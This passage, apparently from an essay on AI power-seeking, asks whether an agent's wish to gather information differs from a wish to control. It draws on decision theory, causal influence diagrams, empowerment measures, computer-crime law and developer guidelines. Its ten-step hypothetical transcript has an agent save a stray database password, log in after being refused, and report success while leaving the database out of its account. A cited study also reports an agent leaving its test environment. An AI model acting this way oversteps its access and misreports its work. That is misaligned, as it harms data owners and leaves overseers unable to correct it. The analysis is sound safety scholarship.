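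Tarsney treats free information as one way of gaining options. He describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent gains power in his simplest sense if it can choose from all its old lotteries and some new ones. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. But it may not add any, as when the agent sees how a coin landed and the coin is unconnected to the outcomes, because the agent could already have chosen at random.

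Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose a larger set of options than a smaller set contained in it. His strongest result requires the larger set to extend the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can do better whatever it wants. Any expected-utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will then choose the larger set. He suggests money, energy and computing power as rough examples, but admits that this idealises them considerably.

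Most individual facts help with only a narrow range of goals. Knowing where the tax bug is in a piece of billing software helps only with goals that involve that software, while a hundred dollars could help with almost any goal. Nearly every goal requires some information, but different goals usually require different information. If "most widely useful" means that any given unit helps with the most goals, money fits the description better than information does.

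Information has other advantages. An agent can copy a document a thousand times for almost nothing, which it can't do with a server. It can also reuse a fact, unlike money it has spent. It needs information to find and use other resources, although it may also need resources to get information, as Omohundro's chess robot illustrates. Information can also lose its value when circumstances change, as a password does when its owner replaces it.

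An agent can often learn a fact without depriving anyone else of it. Power isn't always competitive either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one has the power to get its outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Gathering information can be part of such a contest too, as when one side learns what the other is planning.

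### When it is better not to know

The simplest exception to Good's theorem arises when gathering information lowers the agent's payoff, as it usually does. If opening each file lowers the payoff by 0.05 of the value of a successful repair, the agent should start with A and keep reading until it knows where the fault is. If the reduction is 0.35 per file, it should edit A without reading any files first. Extra options have drawbacks too. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that more options take longer to consider, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment.

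Risk can also discourage an agent from gathering information, but it doesn't always. Tarsney notes that an agent may accept some risk to reach a position with more options. In the four-file case, suppose that an agent that reads everything has a probability *p* of being shut down before the repair. Reading succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and guessing with probability 0.4, so the agent should read as long as *p* is below 0.6. This assumes that it regards being shut down as no worse than failing this one task. An agent that also cared about its later tasks would be more cautious.

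An agent can also be worse off because others know it has information. Suppose a used server is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound one is worth $400 to its seller and $500 to a buyer, and a faulty one is worth nothing to either. If neither can tell which it is, it is worth $200 on average to the seller and $250 to the buyer, so they can agree on $225. Now suppose the buyer knows that the seller has tested the server but can't check the result. A seller with a sound server won't accept less than $400, and one with a faulty server will accept anything. The buyer won't pay $400 or more for a server worth $250 on average, and at any lower price only faulty servers are for sale. So there is no sale, and the free test has cost the seller $25 on average. The test changed the buyer's behaviour, which Good's assumptions rule out.

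Gallow describes a stranger case, in which an agent called Sia, who wants only paperclips, gives up some of them to stay ignorant. A predictor that is never wrong has already given her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would later hand one back, and none otherwise. Before that choice, she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning what it predicted. Sia always chooses the action that she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. If she knows the prediction, handing back a paperclip just leaves her with one fewer, so she won't do it, and the predictor will have given her nothing. If she doesn't know, she hands one back, because doing so is a sign that she received the 100. Ignorance therefore leaves her with 100 − 1 − 90 = 9 paperclips instead of none.

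This result depends on a disputed assumption about how rational agents choose over time. If Sia could stick to a plan, she could learn the prediction, hand back one paperclip anyway and finish with 99. But she can't trust herself to keep to the plan once she has the information.

Good's theorem can also fail for agents that don't maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in which rational agents may give extra weight to worse outcomes, and argued that such agents can have good reason to refuse free evidence. Suppose an agent can leave some software alone, for a guaranteed payoff of 0.8, or install a patch, for a payoff of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The patch is equally likely to work or fail, and a free test predicts the result with 90% accuracy. The agent would install the patch only after a favourable test.

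For an expected-utility maximiser, taking the test is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85, which is better than the 0.8 from leaving the software alone. An agent of Buchak's kind might instead multiply the value of an improvement by *p*², where *p* is its probability of getting that improvement. After a favourable test, this agent values the patch at 0.9² = 0.81, so it would install the patch. Before the test, it has a 0.95 probability of ending up with at least 0.8, and a 0.45 probability of getting the further 0.2. It values this plan at 0.95² × 0.8 + 0.45² × 0.2, or about 0.76, so it prefers to skip the test and leave the software alone. It refuses the evidence because it might be misled into a choice that is riskier than it now wants.

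*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't hold for agents with imprecise beliefs either, given plausible theories of how they should decide. Such an agent might put the chance of a fault between 0.2 and 0.6 without settling on one number.

### From "is useful for" to "will be pursued"

Even where information is useful, an agent may not try to get it. Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what would be rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, every expected-utility maximiser that wants the tax fault fixed would find it useful to know where the fault is, but it has no reason to look if it has an easier way to finish the job.

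Gallow then asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. In a one-off choice between any two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or several stages, he finds that the agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and giving itself more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement. An agent that improves its own thinking may even leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards.

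His argument against cognitive enhancement applies only partly to reading files. If an outcome includes only whether the agent read the files and whether it fixed the fault, reading all four leaves less to chance than guessing, because it makes the repair certain. If an outcome also includes where the fault was and which file the agent edited, reading and guessing leave the same amount to chance, because each can lead to four outcomes, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

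The bias towards later choices does favour reading. An agent that edits without reading has four plans to choose from. One that reads first can choose which file to edit for each of four possible findings, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 plans. Suppose the agent has an independent random desire, drawn from the same normal distribution, for each combination of where the fault is, which file it edits and whether it read first. It will then prefer to read first in about 80% of cases, so free information is convergent in Gallow's modest sense of having better than even odds. It can still prefer to edit without reading because its desires can include a dislike of having read, which Good's theorem excludes.

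*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) draws a distinction similar to Gallow's and adds a third claim. Goal Realization holds that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds that agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that arguments for Goal Realization don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

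Under its assumptions, Good's theorem firmly supports Goal Realization for information. The step to Goal Pursuit is also easier for information than for money or control, because opening a permitted file takes almost no effort and rarely conflicts with anything else the agent wants. But an agent that cares about privacy has a reason not to read an employee's private messages, even though they may be useful. The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent would gather information at humanity's expense.

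Thorstad's objections to the POWER theorems have less force against Good's theorem. One objection is to counting possible goals. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. By the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, most reward functions should now favour entering this network. Either that is true, and designers have an easy way to make agents safe, or a sensible agent would see that the states are all much alike, and counting them is a poor guide to its behaviour.

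He also objects that we can learn little about an actual agent from facts about permuted goals. Someone who assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her could hardly have ended up with those values swapped. Good's theorem doesn't involve counting or permuting goals, since it applies to each agent with the goals it actually has. But the argument that free options never hurt doesn't depend on counting goals either, so information has no special advantage here.

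Thorstad also notes that when people argue that AI agents will pursue a resource because it is useful, they often assume that the agents optimise for goals, which may not be obvious. As evidence that language models weigh competing aims, he reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to give people tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence about agents, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently when it has tools and a task to finish.

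Tarsney himself cautions that agents can't always rank their options by power without knowing their goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds only one outcome bad prefers the first position, which guarantees it a good outcome, while the second gives it a good outcome with probability 5/6. An agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the second position, which gives it that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict what agents are more likely to choose under every distribution of goals that meets his conditions.

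Information has the same problem, as the folder and the date show. An observer who doesn't know an agent's task can predict that it will take free information over none, but often can't predict which file it will open first. Tarsney finds that power predicts behaviour better when an agent has a real chance of nearly absolute power, because such power is attractive whatever the agent's goals. The equivalent for information would be a chance to learn nearly everything relevant at once, but agents more often have to choose which files to spend their time on.

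He leaves open the case of agents that care about their own actions as well as the results. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is about as likely to be averse to seeking power as attracted to it. But developers know something about the agents they train, and can influence what those agents are averse to. For example, they could train an agent to read every tax table it can find but avoid password files, even when a password would help it finish the job.

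## Can theory separate wanting to know from wanting to control?

A rational agent can have a reason to find something out without having any reason to change it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that these two incentives arise under different conditions, which an analyst can check from a causal diagram of the agent's situation without knowing the probabilities or rewards. Their result is the strongest formal case that the two incentives differ in kind, but it assumes that the agent doesn't choose what to observe.

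### Two tests on one diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. One point is the agent's decision, at least one is the utility that the agent tries to maximise, and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first affects the second. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent knows that fact when it decides.

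Suppose an agent has to repair billing software and may edit one file. In a diagram of this task, the location of the fault and the agent's edit both have arrows to the final state of the code, which has an arrow to the test result. The test result is the utility. The diagram also includes the password to the customer database, but no arrows connect it to anything.

To test whether a fact could have value of information, the analyst adds an arrow from the fact to the decision, as if the agent could see it. The fact could be valuable if learning it might improve a prediction of the result, even for somebody who already knew the decision and everything else the agent had observed. The location of the fault passes this test because whether a given edit works depends on where the fault was, but the password fails because learning it would not improve the prediction.

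The test for control is simpler. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its utility depends on how its decision affects that variable, leaving aside the decision's other effects. Such an incentive is possible if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. The state of the code passes this test, but the location of the fault doesn't because the edit can't change where the fault was.

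The agent would do better if the fault were always in the first file it tried. Decision theorists already called the benefit of being able to set a variable "value of control". Everitt and colleagues introduced their narrower concept because value of control also covers variables the agent cannot influence.

In a diagram with one decision, no variable can have both value of information and an instrumental control incentive. Everitt and colleagues define value of information only for variables that the decision doesn't affect, while a variable can have a control incentive only if the decision affects it.

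Designers can also remove the incentive to control while keeping the incentive to know. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts change users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate people. Designers could instead train a separate model of users' preferences and reward the system for the clicks that model predicts. The system would then gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions, but it would still benefit from knowing what people like. This only works if the model predicts what users would click on given their original opinions, without the effect of posts they have already seen.

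The tests show whether the arrows allow an incentive, but not how strong it is, so they wouldn't show whether an agent cares more about learning one thing or controlling another.

### When looking is an action

An agent with a shell decides what to read before it decides what to edit, so the diagram needs another point for what the agent knows when it makes the edit. The decision to read affects this knowledge, which affects the edit, the code and then the test result. One way to analyse two decisions is to fix how the agent will act at the later one and study only the earlier one. The agent's knowledge then lies on a path from its decision to its utility, so it passes the test for control, and wanting to know where the fault is counts as wanting to control one's own knowledge.

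This is harmless in itself, since the agent only has to open a file. But the test also applies to everything else on the path. Suppose the agent lacks permission to read the error log but could change the access settings. The path then runs from the agent's decision through the settings to its knowledge, and then to the test result. The agent may have an incentive to control the settings, although they are useful to it only as a way to learn. The same applies to a monitoring tool it could install, or a colleague it could pressure into answering a question.

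*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a related incentive to intervene for better information. In such cases, forcing a variable to a fixed value is worth nothing, but changing how it varies can be valuable. In the earlier example with four files, the error log names only the folder, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time. If the agent made the log name the same folder every time, it would learn nothing from the log and succeed only 40% of the time. If it made the log name the exact file, it would always succeed. Control over the log is therefore worth 0.4, all of it from better information.

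An agent can also make something easier to predict by changing it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the recommender might choose posts that provoke strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

The tests therefore separate learning about a variable from controlling that same variable. An agent that wants to learn may still have a reason to control other variables that determine what it can see.

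### A lock with ten codes

POWER, which averages how well an agent could do over many possible goals, can account for information if the agent's beliefs count as part of its state. An agent that has read a code is then in a different state from one that hasn't, even if everything outside the agent is the same.

Suppose an agent's goal is to be in one particular room. Half of the possible goals are rooms behind a lock, and the other half are rooms that anyone can enter. The lock has ten equally likely codes and jams after one wrong attempt. The agent needs one step to enter a room, and it gets a reward of 1 for every step it then spends in the right one. With these rewards, the scaling in the formula for POWER cancels the discounting of later rewards, so POWER equals the agent's average chance of success:

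| The agent's position | Open rooms | Locked rooms | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the code | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Has read the code | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a key instead | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Turner and colleagues count one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states where POWER is higher. If an agent can either read a note containing the code to a lock or miss its only chance to do so, reading the note is exactly as useful to the agent as being handed a key. By this definition, reading the note seeks more POWER than leaving it unread.

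The gain of 0.45 is also the average value of the code over all the possible goals, since the code is worth 0.9 for half of them and nothing for the other half. In this model, any free fact that is useful for some of the possible goals increases POWER, but by very different amounts. If one goal in a thousand involves the billing software, finding out which of the four files to edit adds only 0.6 / 1000 = 0.0006, and the code adds 750 times as much. These figures depend on the assumed goals. If only one goal in a hundred were behind the lock, the code would add 0.009.

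The result changes if the note is pinned to the wall, where the agent can read it at any time. An agent that wants to enter a locked room can then read the note in one step and enter in the next. Its POWER before reading is (1 + γ) / 2, where γ is the discount rate. With γ = 0.99 this is 0.995, so reading the note adds only 0.005. By this measure, the agent gained nearly all of its power when somebody put the note within its reach. A company that leaves a database password in a readable settings file gives an agent power in much the same way, provided the agent knows where to look and the password is enough to get in. POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally, but a real agent might never think of looking.

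In the lock example, the agent could always have typed any of the ten codes, but it can open the lock reliably only after reading the note. The note adds to the results the agent can reliably achieve, but not to the keystrokes it can make. This is a problem for the idea that learning helps an agent choose from a fixed set of actions while power enlarges the set, because whether the set has grown depends on whether its members are keystrokes or results. Similarly, the agent could always have edited the faulty file, but it couldn't reliably fix the bug until it found that file.

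### Information gain and empowerment

Information theory has measures for both wanting to know and wanting to control, and both are based on mutual information. The mutual information between two variables is the average amount, in bits, that learning one reveals about the other. An agent motivated by information gain looks for observations that have high mutual information with something it doesn't know. For example, it gains log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, by reading a code with ten equally likely values.

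Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of control in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent could send through its actions to its own later sensor readings:

empowerment = max over p(*a*) of I(*a*; *s*)

Here *a* is a sequence of actions, *s* is what the agent senses afterwards, I is mutual information, and p(*a*) is the probability that the agent chooses *a*. Klyubin and colleagues were looking for a general motive that could help animals survive, since an animal killed by a mistake can't learn from it. They point out that bacteria gain options from sugar, chimpanzees from status, and people from money.

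Information gain measures how much the agent learns about the world, while empowerment measures how much the agent can change what it will later perceive. Mutual information is symmetric, but empowerment isn't, because it assumes that the agent can choose its actions freely.

Now suppose the agent has to type a code into the lock and then sees whether it opens. If it doesn't know the code, each of the ten values has a one-in-ten chance of working. Its choice doesn't change what it should expect to see, so its empowerment over the lock is zero. If it knows the code, it can choose whether the lock opens or stays shut, so its empowerment is one bit.

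| What the agent gets | Information gain | Empowerment over the lock |
|---|---|---|
| The code | 3.3 bits | 1 bit |
| An irrelevant number from 0 to 9 | 3.3 bits | 0 |
| A key | 0 | 1 bit |

An agent that cared only about information gain would value the irrelevant number as highly as the code and have no use for the key. An agent that cared only about empowerment would want the code or the key and ignore the number. So the motives are different, and a designer could in principle build an agent with only one. But both agents would read the code, and Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent's empowerment can increase when it knows the state of its environment.

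### Measuring control in language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a way to estimate this quantity for agents that work through text. Older methods count how often each action leads to each state, which fails when the same state can be described in many ways. Song and colleagues instead trained a network to turn descriptions into short lists of numbers, and estimated how much knowing the agent's action helps to predict what it will observe later. Their version measures the influence of the actions an agent actually takes, not the most influence it could have. In simple games where they could calculate the correct values, the rank correlations between those values and the estimates were 0.80 to 0.94.

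They then looked at what happens when an agent gains access. They used a simulated website for managing an online shop and turned off the automatic login, so the agent had to find and enter the username and password. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Without the memory it failed in all 20 runs, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182. The prompt template in the paper's appendix gives the address of the page with the credentials, and the tasks required a login, so the agent wasn't breaking in.

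Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, and Song and colleagues attribute the negative value to their approximation. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a valid username gives no access without the right password. The estimator didn't use task rewards, so developers might be able to detect when an agent has gained access without having to list every kind of access in advance.

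Song and colleagues measured the effect of typing credentials, not reading them. Their result supports the claim that using a password increases an agent's control, but it doesn't show how much of the increase comes when the agent opens the page containing the password. That part may be hard to detect, because an agent that always reads the page and then logs in gives the estimator little to compare with.

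The measure also reflects things other than power. Song and colleagues mainly propose it as an indicator of general capability. In one game, it fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when they stopped asking the agent to reason step by step, which presumably made the agent less competent rather than less inclined to seek power. In a simulated copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside websites in about 40% of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it did badly at its tasks. In a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, smaller models had higher estimated empowerment because they made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages. Song and colleagues accept that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

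### What happens to everyone else

POWER and empowerment describe only the agent, not how its actions affect other people. Suppose the owner of the lock knows the code and has the same range of possible goals as the agent. The owner's POWER is 1, and it stays at 1 when the agent reads the code. If the agent then changes the code, the owner's POWER falls to 0.55, while the agent's stays at 1. Reading usually doesn't reduce what the owner can do, but taking over a server or spending a budget does.

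Reading is harder to undo, though. A company can take back a server or cancel a permission, but it usually can't take back what an agent has learned. Deleting the record of the agent's episode doesn't help if the agent has saved what it read or sent it somewhere else. The company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it can't do the same for a customer's medical history.

Information can also be valuable to one person only because other people don't have it. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge means learning early what everyone will eventually find out, such as next year's weather. Discovery means finding something that would stay hidden unless somebody looked for it, such as the properties of a material.

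In Hirshleifer's main example, people trade claims to next year's corn. Each person will have 200 units in a good year, which has a probability of 0.6, and 80 units in a bad year. A claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn if it pays out only in a good year, and 0.5 if it pays out only in a bad year. Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. He sells his 80 bad-year claims, which he knows are worthless, for 40 units of today's corn. He uses that corn to buy about 133 more good-year claims, giving him about 333 units next year instead of 200.

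The prospect of secretly learning which kind of year it will be raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everybody learns it at once, prices adjust, nobody can gain by trading, and expected utility stays at 9.54. Neither case produces any extra corn, so whatever one person gains from a secret forecast comes from the others.

Foreknowledge can benefit everyone if people can also change what they produce. Hirshleifer supposes that each person can invest one unit of today's corn to get either 25 extra units in a good year or 24 in a bad one. If everybody knows the year will be good, they all invest for a good year and produce more corn. But someone who alone knows this does better by investing for a bad year, because the 24 bad-year units sell for 12 units of today's corn and the 25 good-year units for only 7.5. He profits from his knowledge, but the community still gets an investment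 that is useless in a good year.

Finding the fault in the billing software is a discovery, and the company gains without anybody losing. An agent that reads a rival company's bid the day before a contract is awarded has foreknowledge. Everyone may see the bid soon anyway, and reading it early is useful mainly for beating the rival.

### Where knowing and controlling coincide

For most facts, reading is reasonably distinct from taking control. A tax table is useful for few goals, and the company can still use it after the agent has read it. The distinction fails for credentials and secrets, where one party's position depends on another party not knowing them.

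Suppose a supplier would accept $400 for a server but expects to get $450. If the buyer's agent reads the supplier's private notes and offers $400, the supplier gets $50 less than it expected, although the agent hasn't altered or removed anything. The supplier's ability to get a better price depended on the buyer not knowing how low it would go, so reading the notes gives the agent power over the supplier in the ordinary sense.

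If an agent can reach the login page, learning a valid password raises its POWER and empowerment as much as receiving a key would. An agent trained only to want information would therefore gain access by learning the password, even if it had no interest in access. Whether it would use that access is a separate question about its dispositions.

The owner of a system can separate knowledge from control again by changing what the system accepts. If the lock also required an employee's approval for every entry, an agent that couldn't get the approval would succeed 50% of the time on average, whether or not it had read the code. The supplier has no equivalent protection once the buyer's agent knows its lowest price.

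## Where does exploring end and reconnaissance begin?

An agent can gain access just by reading a password, even if it was looking for something else. The line between exploring and reconnaissance therefore can't depend only on what the agent learns. Reconnaissance means gathering information about a system, or the people who run it, that would help someone get past the system's limits. Security specialists recognise it mainly by its purpose, while computer-crime law relies on a lack of permission and privacy theory focuses on where the information goes.

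### Security: the purpose of the search

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattackers' behaviour. It groups techniques by tactic, which MITRE describes as the "why" of a technique. Reconnaissance and Discovery are the two tactics that most involve looking around.

MITRE defines Reconnaissance as an adversary "trying to gather information they can use to plan future operations." The information may concern the victim's organisation, computers or staff, and the adversary may collect it actively or passively. The adversary can then use it, for example, to get into the victim's network.

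In Discovery, the adversary already has a foothold and "is trying to figure out your environment". Attackers learn about the system and the internal network before deciding how to act, and explore what they can control and what is near their entry point. MITRE notes that they often use tools that come with the operating system.

An agent fixing a company's billing software is already inside the company's systems, so its behaviour looks more like Discovery than like MITRE's Reconnaissance. The broader meaning of reconnaissance used here covers both. But a new programmer also uses the same tools to figure out the environment on the first day of a job. MITRE's definitions can't distinguish the programmer from an intruder, because they assume an adversary. They help a security team describe what an intruder is doing once the team has other evidence that there is one.

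### Law: gates, motives and knowledge

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information (Gibson Dunn, 2021). The Supreme Court interpreted "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for work.

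The Court ruled six to three that he had not broken this law. According to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split Over CFAA Exceeds Authorized Access Issue* (2021), people exceed their authorized access when they obtain information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, meaning that a person either can or can't enter that part of the system. Van Buren could enter the database, so his reason for doing so didn't matter. IPWatchdog (2021) quotes the majority as saying that the provision doesn't cover people with "improper motives for obtaining information that is otherwise available to them".

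The majority had a practical reason for reading the law narrowly. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* describes the majority's concern that a broader reading would turn millions of ordinary people into criminals for breaking their employers' computer policies. Guilt could also depend on whether an employer had worded a rule as a restriction on use or on access. These concerns don't apply to a company instructing an agent, because its instructions carry no criminal penalties. The company can forbid the agent to open the payroll folder, or let the agent open it only for payroll work.

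Akin Gump also points out that the Court didn't explain how a wrongdoer must get round a gate. The Court left open whether a gate has to be technical, like a login screen, or can be a written rule. This matters for agents because they often read a rule before they reach a technical barrier.

Under British law, the person's state of mind also matters. Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not be aiming at any particular program, data or computer, so looking through somebody else's system just to see what is there can be an offence. Someone who types in a stolen password can also commit the offence even if the owner has already changed it, because the attempt need not succeed.

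Both laws apply to people, and neither settles whether a language model can intend or know anything, but they are still useful for comparison. An observer can apply much of the *Van Buren* test by finding out which areas were closed to the person. Under the British Act, the observer also has to establish what the person intended and knew.

### Privacy: where the information goes

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, in 2004. She argues that people expect information about them to move in ways that fit the setting in which they shared it, rather than to stay secret. She judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed on. For example, a patient describing an illness to a doctor in confidence fits the norms of medicine, but the doctor would break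 those norms by telling the patient's employer, even though the doctor had every right to know.

On this theory, an agent can misuse information that it was right to read. Suppose it sees a customer's address while checking an invoice. Reading the address is fine, because the customer gave it to the company for billing. But if the agent then pastes the address into an outside search engine, it sends it to a recipient the customer never agreed to, even though it hasn't crossed any access barrier.

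OpenAI now uses Nissenbaum's term "contextual integrity" in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reproduces an example in which a user asks for a pad thai, and an old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask before telling the new restaurant about the allergy. The model is free to read the email, but if it adds a note about the allergy without asking, OpenAI counts this as a failure to respect contextual integrity.

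### What developers tell their models

OpenAI added a rule about scope to the Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare the model to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The agreement can be implicit, but it has to cover the actions, intermediate goals and costs the user will accept.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) specified that a scope should limit the breadth of the work and the access it needs, and that the model must stay within it even when going outside seems to be in the user's best interest. If the model can't finish the task within the scope, it should tell the user and ask for approval. Hacking and acquiring resources always require explicit authorization.

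A separate rule barred the model from adopting aims of its own such as "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". OpenAI listed data alongside computing power, much as Omohundro treated information as something to acquire. The model could still consider such things as a means of carrying out its instructions, so an agent could read whatever data a task required but couldn't make collecting data its own aim.

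The October 2025 edition was less clear about reading. Its examples of side effects included sending emails, deleting files and expanding permissions, but not opening a file. Its example of a scope built into a product was a coding assistant with "understood boundaries around code modification". A company could follow this guidance and specify exactly what its agent may change without specifying what it may open.

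OpenAI has revised the document several times since then, and the current edition dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions well enough to use good judgment where their instructions run out. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model still must not cross the agreed limits, even in the user's interest. In one example, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

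Mowshowitz highlights a new instruction not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. He regrets that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the guidelines.

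In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic relies more on character and judgment and sets fewer fixed rules. It asks Claude to act like a conscientious professional who stays within what people have asked for and authorised, and who takes care with the information, tools and access they have entrusted to it. Claude should also not seek power in unauthorised ways, and should report that it can't complete a task rather than undermine a safeguard. Both companies therefore make authorisation central, and neither treats information as harmless by default.

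### Five tests for an action

These definitions and norms suggest five things to check about an action. None of them is enough alone.

The most basic test is scope, meaning whether the people in charge have permitted the action. This test comes from the law and from the developers' norms. It can mislead when they have specified what data an agent may collect but not what methods it may use. Suppose a company asks an agent to collect the prices a rival publishes on its website, but the site blocks automated visitors. The company has no authority to let its agent bypass the block, yet bypassing it seems within scope because the prices are public and the company asked for them.

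Information is relevant if it could change what the agent does on the task. If it couldn't, the agent may be looking for something to use elsewhere, which is close to MITRE's idea of gathering information for future operations. The test must use what the agent could have expected before it looked. Otherwise, opening a file would be wrong just because the file turned out to be useless. Relevance alone is too permissive a test. A table of tax rates may be highly relevant, but if it exists only in a customer database that is closed to the agent, the agent still shouldn't break in to get it.

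A third check is whether the action works around a refusal or a barrier. This extends the "gate" test from *Van Buren* to cover written rules and indirect routes. An agent can pass this check and still behave badly if somebody forgot to restrict access. For example, while fixing a tax problem, it could read the whole staff's salaries because the personnel folder was left open.

Concealment matters because supervisors can correct only what they can see. In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI asked models to document their actions and make them easy to monitor. But disclosing an action doesn't make it acceptable. For example, an agent might use an administrator's password to log in to a closed database and accurately report that it did.

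The remaining test is reuse, meaning whether the agent keeps or shares what it learned for purposes outside the task. This test follows from contextual integrity and from OpenAI's rule against accumulating data and credentials. It is too harsh on an agent that sees a password by accident. The agent has in a sense kept the password without doing anything to keep it, because the password stays in the running record the model works from, which the company may store for months.

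### A transcript in ten steps

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why the tests for its billing software are failing and to fix the problem. The agent may read and change anything in the project folder. It has its own account on the company's network and a notes file that it can reread in later tasks. In a document in the folder, the owners ask anyone who needs live customer data to go through the operations team.

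In the table, "disputed" marks the points where reasonable judges would differ. A dash means the test doesn't apply, because the agent isn't gathering anything at that step.

| What the agent does | Scope | Relevance | Barrier | Concealment | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the project and reads the owners' document | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2. Runs the tests and learns that a table of tax rates is missing | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
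| 3. Opens a settings file to see where the table should come from, and sees the password to the customer database | pass | pass | pass | pass | disputed |
| 4. Searches the project folder for another copy of the table | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 5. Requests the table from the database through its own account, and the database refuses | disputed | pass | disputed | pass | pass |
| 6. Looks up which accounts can read the table | disputed | disputed | disputed | pass | pass |
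| 7. Copies the password into its notes for later tasks | disputed | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| 8. Logs in with the password and logs out at once | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 9. Logs in again and copies the table, after which the tests pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 10. Reports that it fixed the problem, without mentioning the database | – | – | – | fail | – |

Step 5 is disputed because of the owners' document. One judge might treat it as a gate that the agent has already read about. Another might answer that tax rates aren't customer data, and that the company gave the agent an account for ordinary requests. The second judge has the better case as long as the agent makes one request and accepts the answer.

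At step 6, the agent could use what it finds to tell the user which people can approve its request, or to choose an account to borrow. MITRE lists searching for valid accounts as a Discovery technique, but a helpful employee might do the same search before writing an email. The owners have already named the operations team, which makes the innocent explanation less likely but still possible. Cases like this help explain OpenAI's remark that the boundary is hard to draw during training.

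A well-behaved agent could avoid the dispute by stopping after step 5. It would report that the table is missing and that the database refused its request, and ask the user to contact the operations team. This takes the company some time but leaves the decision about access with the people responsible for it.

### Seeing, noting, checking and using a password

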